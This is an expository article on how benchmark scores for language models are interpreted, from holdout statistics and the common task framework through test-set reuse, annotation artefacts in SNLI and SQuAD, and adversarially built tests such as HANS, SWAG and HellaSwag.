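# From Test-Set Accuracy to Capability Claims in Evaluating Large Language Models

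## What a score on held-out data measures

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write, translate, answer questions and carry out tasks. To evaluate one, researchers give it problems, score its answers and draw a conclusion from the score. Until about 2017, researchers usually picked one task, such as transcribing speech or sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and used the score to estimate how often a system would be right on more examples of the same kind. They now draw much broader conclusions, up to general statements about what a model can do. The narrower estimate is still the place to begin because it has a mathematical guarantee.

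To build a review sorter, developers collect reviews labelled with the right verdict and split them into two sets. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers on the training set until the outputs match the labels. The developers use the other set, the held-out test set, only for scoring. Accuracy is the share of test items the model gets right, and error is the share it gets wrong. The sets are kept separate because a model can memorise the examples it was trained on, so its score on them doesn't show how well it will judge new reviews. When Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained image and text classifiers directly on the test items, every design scored at least 98.9%.

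A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that a research community uses to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts: a learning problem that defines what to predict, a standard dataset split for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In their example, MNIST, the problem is to identify handwritten digits in small greyscale images, and the metric is accuracy. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so the field treats MNIST as solved.

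### How IBM and DARPA came to keep score

Shared test sets became the norm in language research after a funding collapse. John R. Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the National Academy of Sciences committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation research. Three years later, he criticized speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything definite: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Liberman judges the letter even more devastating than the report in *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research. Most American companies and academics limited themselves to very narrow problems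 or stayed out of the field.

Jelinek went to IBM in 1972. Pierce had wanted a science of language before any more engineering, but Jelinek's group went ahead without one. They ran competing algorithms on fixed training and test sets and compared the results using an automatic metric. Someone who doubted the theory behind a speech recogniser could still check its error rate. Charles Wayne, who started a speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, adopted this approach. He extended it from comparing algorithms to comparing whole research groups, all using the same data and metric.

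The tasks were narrow. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, reprints questions and commands about ships from one early speech task, Resource Management, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" The scorer checks only whether a recogniser got the words right, and doesn't have to decide whether it understands them.

Liberman called the arrangement the common task method, and today it is usually called the common task framework. In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho (2017) describes its three parts: a public training set with labels; enrolled competitors who all try to derive a prediction rule from it; and a referee that runs each submitted rule on test data hidden from the competitors and automatically reports the score. In DARPA's machine translation programme, the National Institute of Standards and Technology was the referee and also produced the hidden data.

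At first, many researchers complained that such frequent testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Liberman thinks it worked largely for managerial reasons. Newcomers got a well-defined task and the data to attempt it, and DARPA got proof of gradual progress that it could use to defend its budget through decades without a hit product. Most of that progress came in small steps, with error rates falling by a fixed percentage a year towards a floor that depended on the task and the quality of the data. So scores were originally used to compare methods and to reassure people who had been disappointed before.

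### From the test items to the next item

How far the referee's number holds beyond the test is a statistical question. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the quantity that the referee computes the empirical error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D_e$ the evaluation set and $|D_e|$ the number of items in it. Each $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ is the rule that scores a single answer. For plain accuracy $\ell$ is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, which makes $\hat{R}(f)$ the share of wrong answers. A user of the model cares about something else, the expected error:

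$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

$R(f)$ is the average over everything the same source of data could produce. Nobody can observe it, so the holdout method estimates it with $\hat{R}(f)$, the average on the held-out data.

The estimate is sound if the evaluation data are independent of the model, the items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and there are enough of them. The first condition rules out training on the evaluation data. The second means that each item is a separate draw from one unchanging source. Under these conditions, the observed error approaches the expected error as the test set grows, by the law of large numbers, and statisticians can bound the gap at any given size. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. A model that depends a little on the test data may still yield a usable estimate, but the bounds can widen considerably, and the test then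 needs more items.

Take a model that gets 800 of 1,000 items right. The standard error of its accuracy, which is the typical size of the luck in drawing those particular items, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving that width takes four times as many items.

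When two models answer the same items, their scores can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose a second model scores 82% on the same 1,000 items, two points above the first. The intervals overlap, and a two-point lead would mean little if the models had taken different tests. But if they differ on only 60 of the shared items, with the second model right on 40 and the first right on 20, the standard error of the lead is about 0.8 points, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

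The 80% therefore supports the forecast that the model will get about four in five further items from the same source right, give or take two and a half percentage points. The forecast does not carry over to a different source, such as restaurant reviews instead of film reviews. The 80% also does not support any claim about understanding. The guarantee holds for every function from inputs to labels, including one that counts exclamation marks, so it cannot distinguish a model that follows a review from one that relies on a superficial correlate of the verdict. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general point as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ on a set of models $F$ yields a more substantial inference $I$ only together with additional assumptions $A$. For a property such as reasoning, those assumptions concern construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports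 reading the score as a measure of that property.

### Test sets that everyone had seen

DARPA's referee protected the independence condition by hiding the test data. As benchmarks spread, researchers stopped hiding it. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the rule in statistics was to lock test sets in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet. He cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The count excludes the trial runs behind each paper.

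Reusing a test set can inflate scores even if no model is trained on the test items. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the standard explanation. A modeller scores a first model on an untouched test set and gets an unbiased estimate of its performance. If the modeller then builds a second model after seeing that score, information about the test set leaks into the second model through the modeller's choices, and its score on the same test set is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Statisticians call the resulting inflation adaptive overfitting.

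Repeated submissions to the same test set can inflate a score far above a model's true accuracy. If a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%. A competitor submits 400 sets of random guesses, keeps the half or so that score slightly above 50%, and submits their majority vote. Each of the kept sets agrees with the hidden answers about 51.3% of the time, and the vote combines these slight advantages into a score of roughly 64%. On fresh questions it would score 50%. Blum and Hardt published this attack in 2015, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the general rate. On a test of $N$ items, the $i$-th model in such a sequence can gain an unearned margin on the order of $\sqrt{i/N}$, so the scores stop being evidence of quality when submissions far outnumber items.

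### What happened on new data

By that reasoning, repeated use should have made scores on the most popular benchmarks of the 2010s unreliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for two of them, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 object classes. They used the original image sources and labelling instructions. Two graduate students took the place of CIFAR-10's student labellers, and for ImageNet the team hired online workers, as its makers had. They ran models published over about a decade on the old and new images.

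| Model | Benchmark | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| cudaconvnet | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| Best ImageNet model | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, and the order hardly moved. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three gaps:

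$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L$ is a model's error, $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the sources they were drawn from. The last bracket is chance variation from sampling the new items, which accounts for about one point at most with 10,000 images. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the part of the drop caused by reusing the old test set. The newest models had the most rounds of tuning behind them, so they should have lost the most if reuse were the main cause, but they lost the least. On ImageNet the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a gain of ten points on the old test came to about eleven on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, compared with 1.11 on ImageNet.

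That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the sources, because the new images were slightly harder. The team could produce this effect at will by changing a detail of data cleaning, which moved scores by 14 points. They knew what fraction of workers had picked each candidate image as an example of its class, and they assembled three ImageNet test sets from one pool, all correctly labelled. Models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test when 93% of workers had picked the images on average, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 11.8 points lower at 73%.

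Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their argument has a gap, because the slope would look the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Kaggle competitions come closer to ruling this out, since each has a public leaderboard that contestants consult throughout and a second test set that the organisers use only once. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two in over one hundred competitions and, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, report little evidence of substantial overfitting.

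Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether ImageNet's ranking of models would hold on a very different dataset. Their dataset matches ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but the classes are different and arbitrary, and software matched images to labels using web captions, with no human check. They trained nine well-known model architectures on it from scratch, fixing an equal tuning budget for each in advance to avoid steering the results toward the ranking they already knew. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The ranking was identical, and the relative gains were nearly so. Plotting each model's improvement over AlexNet on one dataset against its improvement on the other gives a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. Nine models are a small sample, though, and Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work in which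 rankings did not transfer cleanly to some smaller and older image datasets.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. An experiment by Fregonara and colleagues also covers text. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In each run they tried 30 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and chose the best one twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated the result, but usually by less than the variation between reruns of the same design, and the ranking of designs stayed essentially the same. The text tasks fared worse than the image tasks. On one of them, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, the inflation exceeded that variation for four of the eight designs. Thirty trials is also a small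 number compared with years of reuse by a whole field.

### Why the rankings held

Blum and Hardt offered an explanation in the 2015 paper that described their attack. They designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the current best, and proved that it stays accurate over a very large number of submissions. Researchers who ignore small differences and build only on convincing improvements are in effect already using a Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds another reason. Models for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so thousands of submissions amount to far fewer independent attempts at guessing the test. Lucky guessing is also harder when a benchmark has many classes. These explanations are compatible, and the data so far are not enough to single one out.

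The Ladder explanation is limited for language models because most of their leaderboards now report several criteria at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies such leaderboards. With one criterion, only a new record reveals information about the test set, but with many, a mediocre submission may be the best under some weighting of the criteria, so its scores reveal information too. The test-set size needed to track the best of $k$ submissions grows only with $\log k$ if the number of criteria is fixed, but rises to the order of $\sqrt{k}$ if the number of criteria grows in proportion to $\log k$. Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four real leaderboards, using between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. When the leaderboard showed task-by-task results, the attacker took a first place on the reused data that its performance on fresh data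 did not justify in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the leaderboard showed only new overall records. They leave open whether ordinary development ever has the same effect by accident.

Hardt thinks benchmarks contribute rankings to science, rather than scores. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", he writes, and in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He limits this conclusion to the years when all competing models were trained on the same data, since outsiders do not know what current language models have trained on. Practitioners seem to read scores similarly. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 of them, who were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models but often found them too weak to settle product and policy decisions.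 A low score could be enough to rule out deploying a model, but a high score was not enough to justify deployment.

### The task in words and the task in data

Recht's team followed the written procedure for building ImageNet and still ended up with a harder test. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, has terms for this difference between a written description and a dataset. A language task can have an intensional description in words, such as deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, and an extensional one, which is a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs. A score measures performance on the dataset, so applying it to the task described in words requires a separate argument.

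Annotators can verify a dataset by checking that each pair is correct under the task description. Validating it, which means showing that the pairs represent the task well, is less exact. Schlangen's example is a dataset of giraffe photographs with accurate captions, which represents image description poorly but might be adequate for the narrower task of describing giraffes.

Schlangen argues that when a model trained on a dataset $D$ scores well on held-out items from $D$, this strictly shows that $D$ contains the information needed to do the task as $D$ exemplifies it, and that a learning algorithm of this type can extract it. A person taking an intelligence test has experience outside the test, whereas here the benchmark supplies both the training and the test. To claim that the model can do the task as described in words, researchers would want a second dataset $D'$ that implements the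 same description differently, and the model trained on $D$ should do well on $D'$ too. Schlangen saw enormous progress on scores but much less systematic work on whether success at one task carries over to another.

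## High scores reached by unintended cues, 2015 to 2019

Other researchers had already spent several years building second datasets that implement a task differently when Schlangen asked for them. They examined models trained on large collections of examples, many written by paid online workers. The best of these models came close to or exceeded human scores on the original held-out tests, but most of them did far worse on the altered tests.

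### The tests and their human baselines

In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and is scored on how accurately it assigns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it might be true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford dataset for this task, SNLI, with 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers contributed. Each read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more workers chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the official one. Individual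 workers matched the official label 89.0% of the time. This is the closest SNLI has to a human baseline, but it is generous because each worker's own vote helped decide the official label.

MultiNLI repeated the procedure with premises from ten sources, such as fiction, transcribed speech and government reports. Both datasets are still used to evaluate large language models, as in *Lost in Inference* (2024).

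SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension. A model receives a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and returns a stretch of text from the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected 107,785 questions from crowd workers and scored answers in two ways. Exact match is the share of answers identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

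$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, and $R$ is the share of the reference answer's words that the model returned. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough", the exact-match score is 0. $P$ is 1, and $R$ is 2/4 because the scorer ignores articles, so $F_1$ is about 0.67.

To measure human performance on SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer to each test question as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references. People scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, losing points mostly over where a phrase should begin or end. For version 1.1 of the dataset, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.3% and 91.2%. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, measured human F1 on SQuAD by a different method and got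 80.7%. Whether a model scored above or below human level could therefore depend on which human figure was used.

GLUE and SuperGLUE each combine several tasks into one score. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathered nine existing datasets, including MultiNLI. A model receives one sentence or a pair and returns a judgement, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. Developers upload the model's answers to a website, which averages the nine task scores with equal weight. The stated aim was to evaluate general language understanding, but *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) disputed that GLUE does so.

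GLUE suited a new way of building models. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model, BERT, on a very large body of unlabelled text (pretraining) and then on each task's examples (fine-tuning). BERT raised the best GLUE score by 7.7 points, to 80.5.

Seven months later, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people score. They hired crowd workers with no expertise, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. The average score was 87.1. They call this estimate conservative, and their results support this. On Quora question pairs, BERT beat the workers by 12.6 points of F1, but it had trained on 364,000 examples, and Nangia and Bowman could not write instructions that reproduced the dataset's labels. On items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT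 83.5. When BERT was trained on at most 500 examples per task, its overall score dropped to 68.5.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced most of GLUE's tasks with harder ones. In one, a model reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. In another, it decides whether "board" has the same sense in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. People averaged 89.8, and the best BERT-based baseline averaged 71.5.

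### How quickly models passed them

| Test | Released | Early score | Human score | Later score above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, accuracy | August 2015 | 78.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 by May 2018 |
| SQuAD, exact match | June 2016 | 40.4 | 82.3 | 82.7 in January 2018 |
| SQuAD, F1 | June 2016 | 51.0 | 91.2 | 93.2 in October 2018 |
| GLUE, average | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 88.4 in July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE, average | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 90.3 by March 2021 |

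The press treated such results as measures of reading ability. When systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD, Fortune ran the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Alibaba's lead of 0.14 points could easily have been luck, since the standard error on a test of roughly 10,000 questions is about 0.4 points. The same system's F1 score was 88.6, below the human score of 91.2.

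Models beat the human score on GLUE after about two months. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them, and Wang and colleagues said they built SuperGLUE because the room for improvement on GLUE was shrinking. Models beat the human score on SuperGLUE in less than two years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, recorded a score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa and noted that this was an average, so models had not necessarily passed people on every task. *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper on the model, calls the result a milestone but concedes that it is "by no means" human-level understanding.

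The human score in that comparison is also imprecise. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), some of SuperGLUE's human scores come from the majority vote of five workers on only 100 items per task. An accuracy of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of three points. Even the average of eight such scores would have a standard error of about one point, which is twice DeBERTa's lead.

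### Guessing the label without the premise

Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise should depend on both sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested whether the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets require both by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier, which only counts words and word pairs, labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

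One SNLI item shows how this is possible. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Workers had to supply a true, a possible and a false sentence, and these are the results:

| Hypothesis | Cue | Label |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | a vague number | entailment |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | an added purpose | neutral |
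| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | a negation | contradiction |

A reader can still guess all three kinds of sentence without seeing the premise. The quickest way to write a sentence that must be true is to repeat the caption with less detail. A worker can write one that might be true by adding a motive the caption doesn't mention, and a false one by adding "not". Across the dataset, negation words such as "nobody" and "never" mark contradictions. Length is also a clue, since half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral. The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors (true) and that some puppies are running to catch a stick (possible). "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment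 in the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts, meaning unintended regularities that let a model find the answer without doing the task. Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, was a co-author.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check with a neural network on ten datasets. The network beat the score from always guessing the most common label on six of them, reaching 69.0% on SNLI, and gained nothing on the other four. On one dataset, which software had built from older annotations, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published model result of 80.6%. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which workers had been asked to write hypotheses.

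To test whether models given both sentences also used the cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those their hypothesis classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), and scored three leading models on each part. The best model, DIIN, got 86.5% of SNLI right overall, 93.4% of the easy items and 72.7% of the hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched test set, which has the same genres as the training data, it got 87.6% of the easy items and 64.1% of the hard ones. They concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues. Items could also be hard for other reasons, such as a doubtful label, so the gap is only an upper bound on what the cues contributed.

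### Why the held-out test missed it

SNLI's makers followed the holdout method properly and even kept each photo caption in only one of the training, development and test sets. But the cue comes from the workers' writing habits, and the same workers wrote all three sets.

Poliak and colleagues measure how strongly a word $w$ gives away a label $l$ with a simple proportion:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

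Suppose 90% of the training hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions. A model that learns to answer "contradiction" whenever the word occurs will be right on 90% of those items. It will also be right on about 90% of the test items containing the word, because the test items are i.i.d. draws from the same source. Held-out data can expose a model's reliance on a pattern that arose by chance in the training set, because such a pattern rarely recurs in a fresh sample, but not its reliance on an artefact, which the source produces in both sets.

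The score still reliably predicts accuracy on further captions from the same workers. But to tell whether a model is inferring or following the cue, researchers need items on which the two methods would give different answers, and such items are rare in data from the original source.

### Items on which the cue gives the wrong answer

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, made such items for SQuAD by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. They suspected that models were looking for a sentence that shared words with the question, so they generated sentences that did this without answering it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the procedure has four steps:

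1. Software changes key words in the question, so that ABC becomes NBC and domestic becomes foreign.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and others discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

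Jia and Liang then tried every surviving sentence on the model and kept the one that lowered its F1 the most. Across 16 published models, average F1 on 1,000 questions fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but much of that drop comes from counting the worst of up to five attempts, since people make occasional mistakes on any paragraph. In a fairer comparison, using one surviving sentence chosen at random, human F1 fell by 3.4 points and the models' average fell by almost 29.

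Shared words similarly misled the inference models. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although it contains all the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) listed three shortcuts that would get such pairs wrong. A model might accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words. It might accept any unbroken run of words from the premise, and so wrongly infer from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. Or it might accept any complete phrase or clause in the premise, and so wrongly infer from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer on only half of them.

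McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. All four were almost always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would give 50%. BERT got 39% on one kind of misleading pair and 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, while linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether or not the shortcuts worked, so they were evidently not using them.

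Much of this comes from the training data. MultiNLI contains 2,158 training pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut gives the right label and 261 on which it doesn't, so a model that uses the shortcut is right on 89% of them. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy moved from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two versions of BERT scored nearly the same on the standard test but behaved very differently on misleading pairs. The added examples only partly fixed the problem. When the team left out some templates, BERT handled several of those correctly but scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis.

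*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) traced BERT's best score on an argument task, 77%, almost entirely to unintended cues. That score was three points below that of people without training in the task. The model receives a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim, and it picks the warrant that supports the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, had argued that looking at which words or phrases occur would not solve it.

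Niven and Kao doubted the result because nobody had given BERT the knowledge about search engines and monopolies that such an item seems to require. They found that choosing the warrant containing "not" is possible on 64% of the items and correct on 61% of those. Using this rule where it applies and guessing elsewhere gives about 57% accuracy. BERT also used other cues, since its best run reached 71% when it received only the two warrants, without the claim or reason.

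A score of 71% from the warrants alone shows that cues could have produced most of the result, but doesn't show that they did. To test this, Niven and Kao added a copy of each test item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. Each pair of warrants then appears twice with opposite answers, so any rule that uses only the warrants gets one right and one wrong. BERT, trained on the original items, fell to an average of 50% and a maximum of 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

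### What the models had learned besides cues

That conclusion fits the argument task, which had only 1,210 training examples, better than it fits the larger datasets. SNLI's hard items are the ones the hypothesis classifier got wrong, and guessing would get a third of them right. DIIN got 72.7% right, so its score on those items must have come mostly from something other than the cues that classifier had found.

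*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a test of whether pretrained models rely on the hypothesis alone. With the premise deleted from MultiNLI items, BERT and two successors dropped to about 35%, the score for always guessing the most common label, while one older type of network scored 45%. Had the pretrained models relied only on the hypothesis, they should have stayed above 50%, as classifiers trained only on hypotheses do. The test isn't decisive, because items without a premise are unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could lower the scores. *AmericasNLI* (2021), which extends the task to Indigenous languages of the Americas, compares models trained with and without premises. In two of its set-ups, all but one of the models did better with the premise. In a third, which used machine-translated test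 items, hypothesis-only models did better in five languages.

GLUE also included a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference items that had been checked for artefacts. Classifiers given only the hypothesis and trained on SNLI and MultiNLI got 32.7% and 36.4% of the items right, respectively, which is close to chance. On a correlation scale where 0 means guessing, the best systems of mid-2019 scored 0.42 on this set and people scored 0.80. The systems did well above chance where hypothesis-only cues were useless, but they reached only about half the human score, even though systems had already passed the human score on the main GLUE benchmark.

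Progress on SQuAD carried over to Jia and Liang's distracting sentences as well. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, compares the best SQuAD model in their study with two pretrained ones:

| Model | Year | SQuAD F1 | Worst added sentence | Random added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

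The newer models gained eight points on the original test and 30 and 27 points on the altered ones. If they had merely become better at matching words, they should have gained little or nothing on the altered tests. Yet papers kept citing the 2017 failures as if they described current systems, which is part of Bowman's complaint about how researchers report such results.

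## Tests designed to make models fail, 2018 to 2021

Jia and Liang, like Niven and Kao, altered existing tests after models had learned the cues in them. From 2018, other researchers looked for model failures while building the dataset. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, had proposed a similar contest. One contestant corrupts a real sentence, and the other sees both versions in random order and has to identify the fake. A good corrupter, in Smith's account, stumps the models of the day, though not all of them equally. Difficulty in such a contest is therefore relative to one generation of models, as it turned out to be for most datasets built this way.

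### Letting a machine write the wrong answers

SNLI's cues came from the habits of the people who wrote it. For *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) therefore had a language model write the wrong answers and used other models to pick the ones hardest to spot. Each SWAG question gives a video caption and the start of the next one, and asks which of four endings is most likely. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In the wrong ones, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone as the music plays, or watches the dancers from the crowd.

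The construction runs as follows:

1. Software takes two successive captions of a video. The second one supplies the right ending.
2. A language model writes 1,023 other endings for the question, and nine of them become its provisional wrong answers.
3. Classifiers train on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. On the remaining 20%, the software finds wrong endings that the classifiers rate below the real one. It swaps two per question for unused candidates that the classifiers find more convincing.
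5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with a new random split until the classifiers stop getting worse. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.
6. A crowd worker ranks the real ending against five surviving fakes. The question enters the dataset if the real ending comes first or second, minus any fake that the worker ranked best or called gibberish.

Adversarial filtering builds a test set by keeping the candidate examples that a reference model gets wrong. SWAG's reference model was a group of four simple classifiers that relied mainly on style, such as the length of an ending and its choice of words.

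The filter removed the kind of artefact it was designed to remove. A word-counting classifier like the one that scored 67% on SNLI got 29.0% of SWAG's 113,000 questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model scored 59.2%, and the majority vote of five crowd workers was right on 88% of a sample of 100 questions. But one model scored about 43% when given only the endings, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtler artefacts probably remained.

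### How SWAG fell to BERT

BERT scored over 86% on SWAG before the end of 2018. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested it on versions of SWAG with information missing:

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The context and the endings | 86.7% |
| The endings only | 74.8% |
| The endings only, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |

Even with no context and scrambled endings, BERT did slightly better than the best earlier model had done with the full context and intact endings. It had mostly learned to tell human writing from machine writing, which was enough to find the right ending because every wrong one was machine-written.

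SWAG's weakness was the language model that wrote its endings. When the team repeated the filtering with BERT as the reference model, BERT's accuracy on the original endings never dropped below about 75%, because the pool contained too few convincing fakes. When OpenAI's GPT, a stronger language model, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

HellaSwag kept SWAG's format but used GPT to write the false endings and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, to filter them. It also added passages from the how-to website WikiHow. The length of the endings had to be tuned because GPT is more likely to make a mistake in a longer ending. After filtering, BERT still found the real ending 35% of the time when endings were one sentence long, 40% at two sentences and 50% at three. People also rely on these mistakes to spot false endings. Before workers removed the false endings that sounded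 realistic, people scored 93.5% on the long WikiHow endings but only 60% on the much shorter video captions. HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings for WikiHow.

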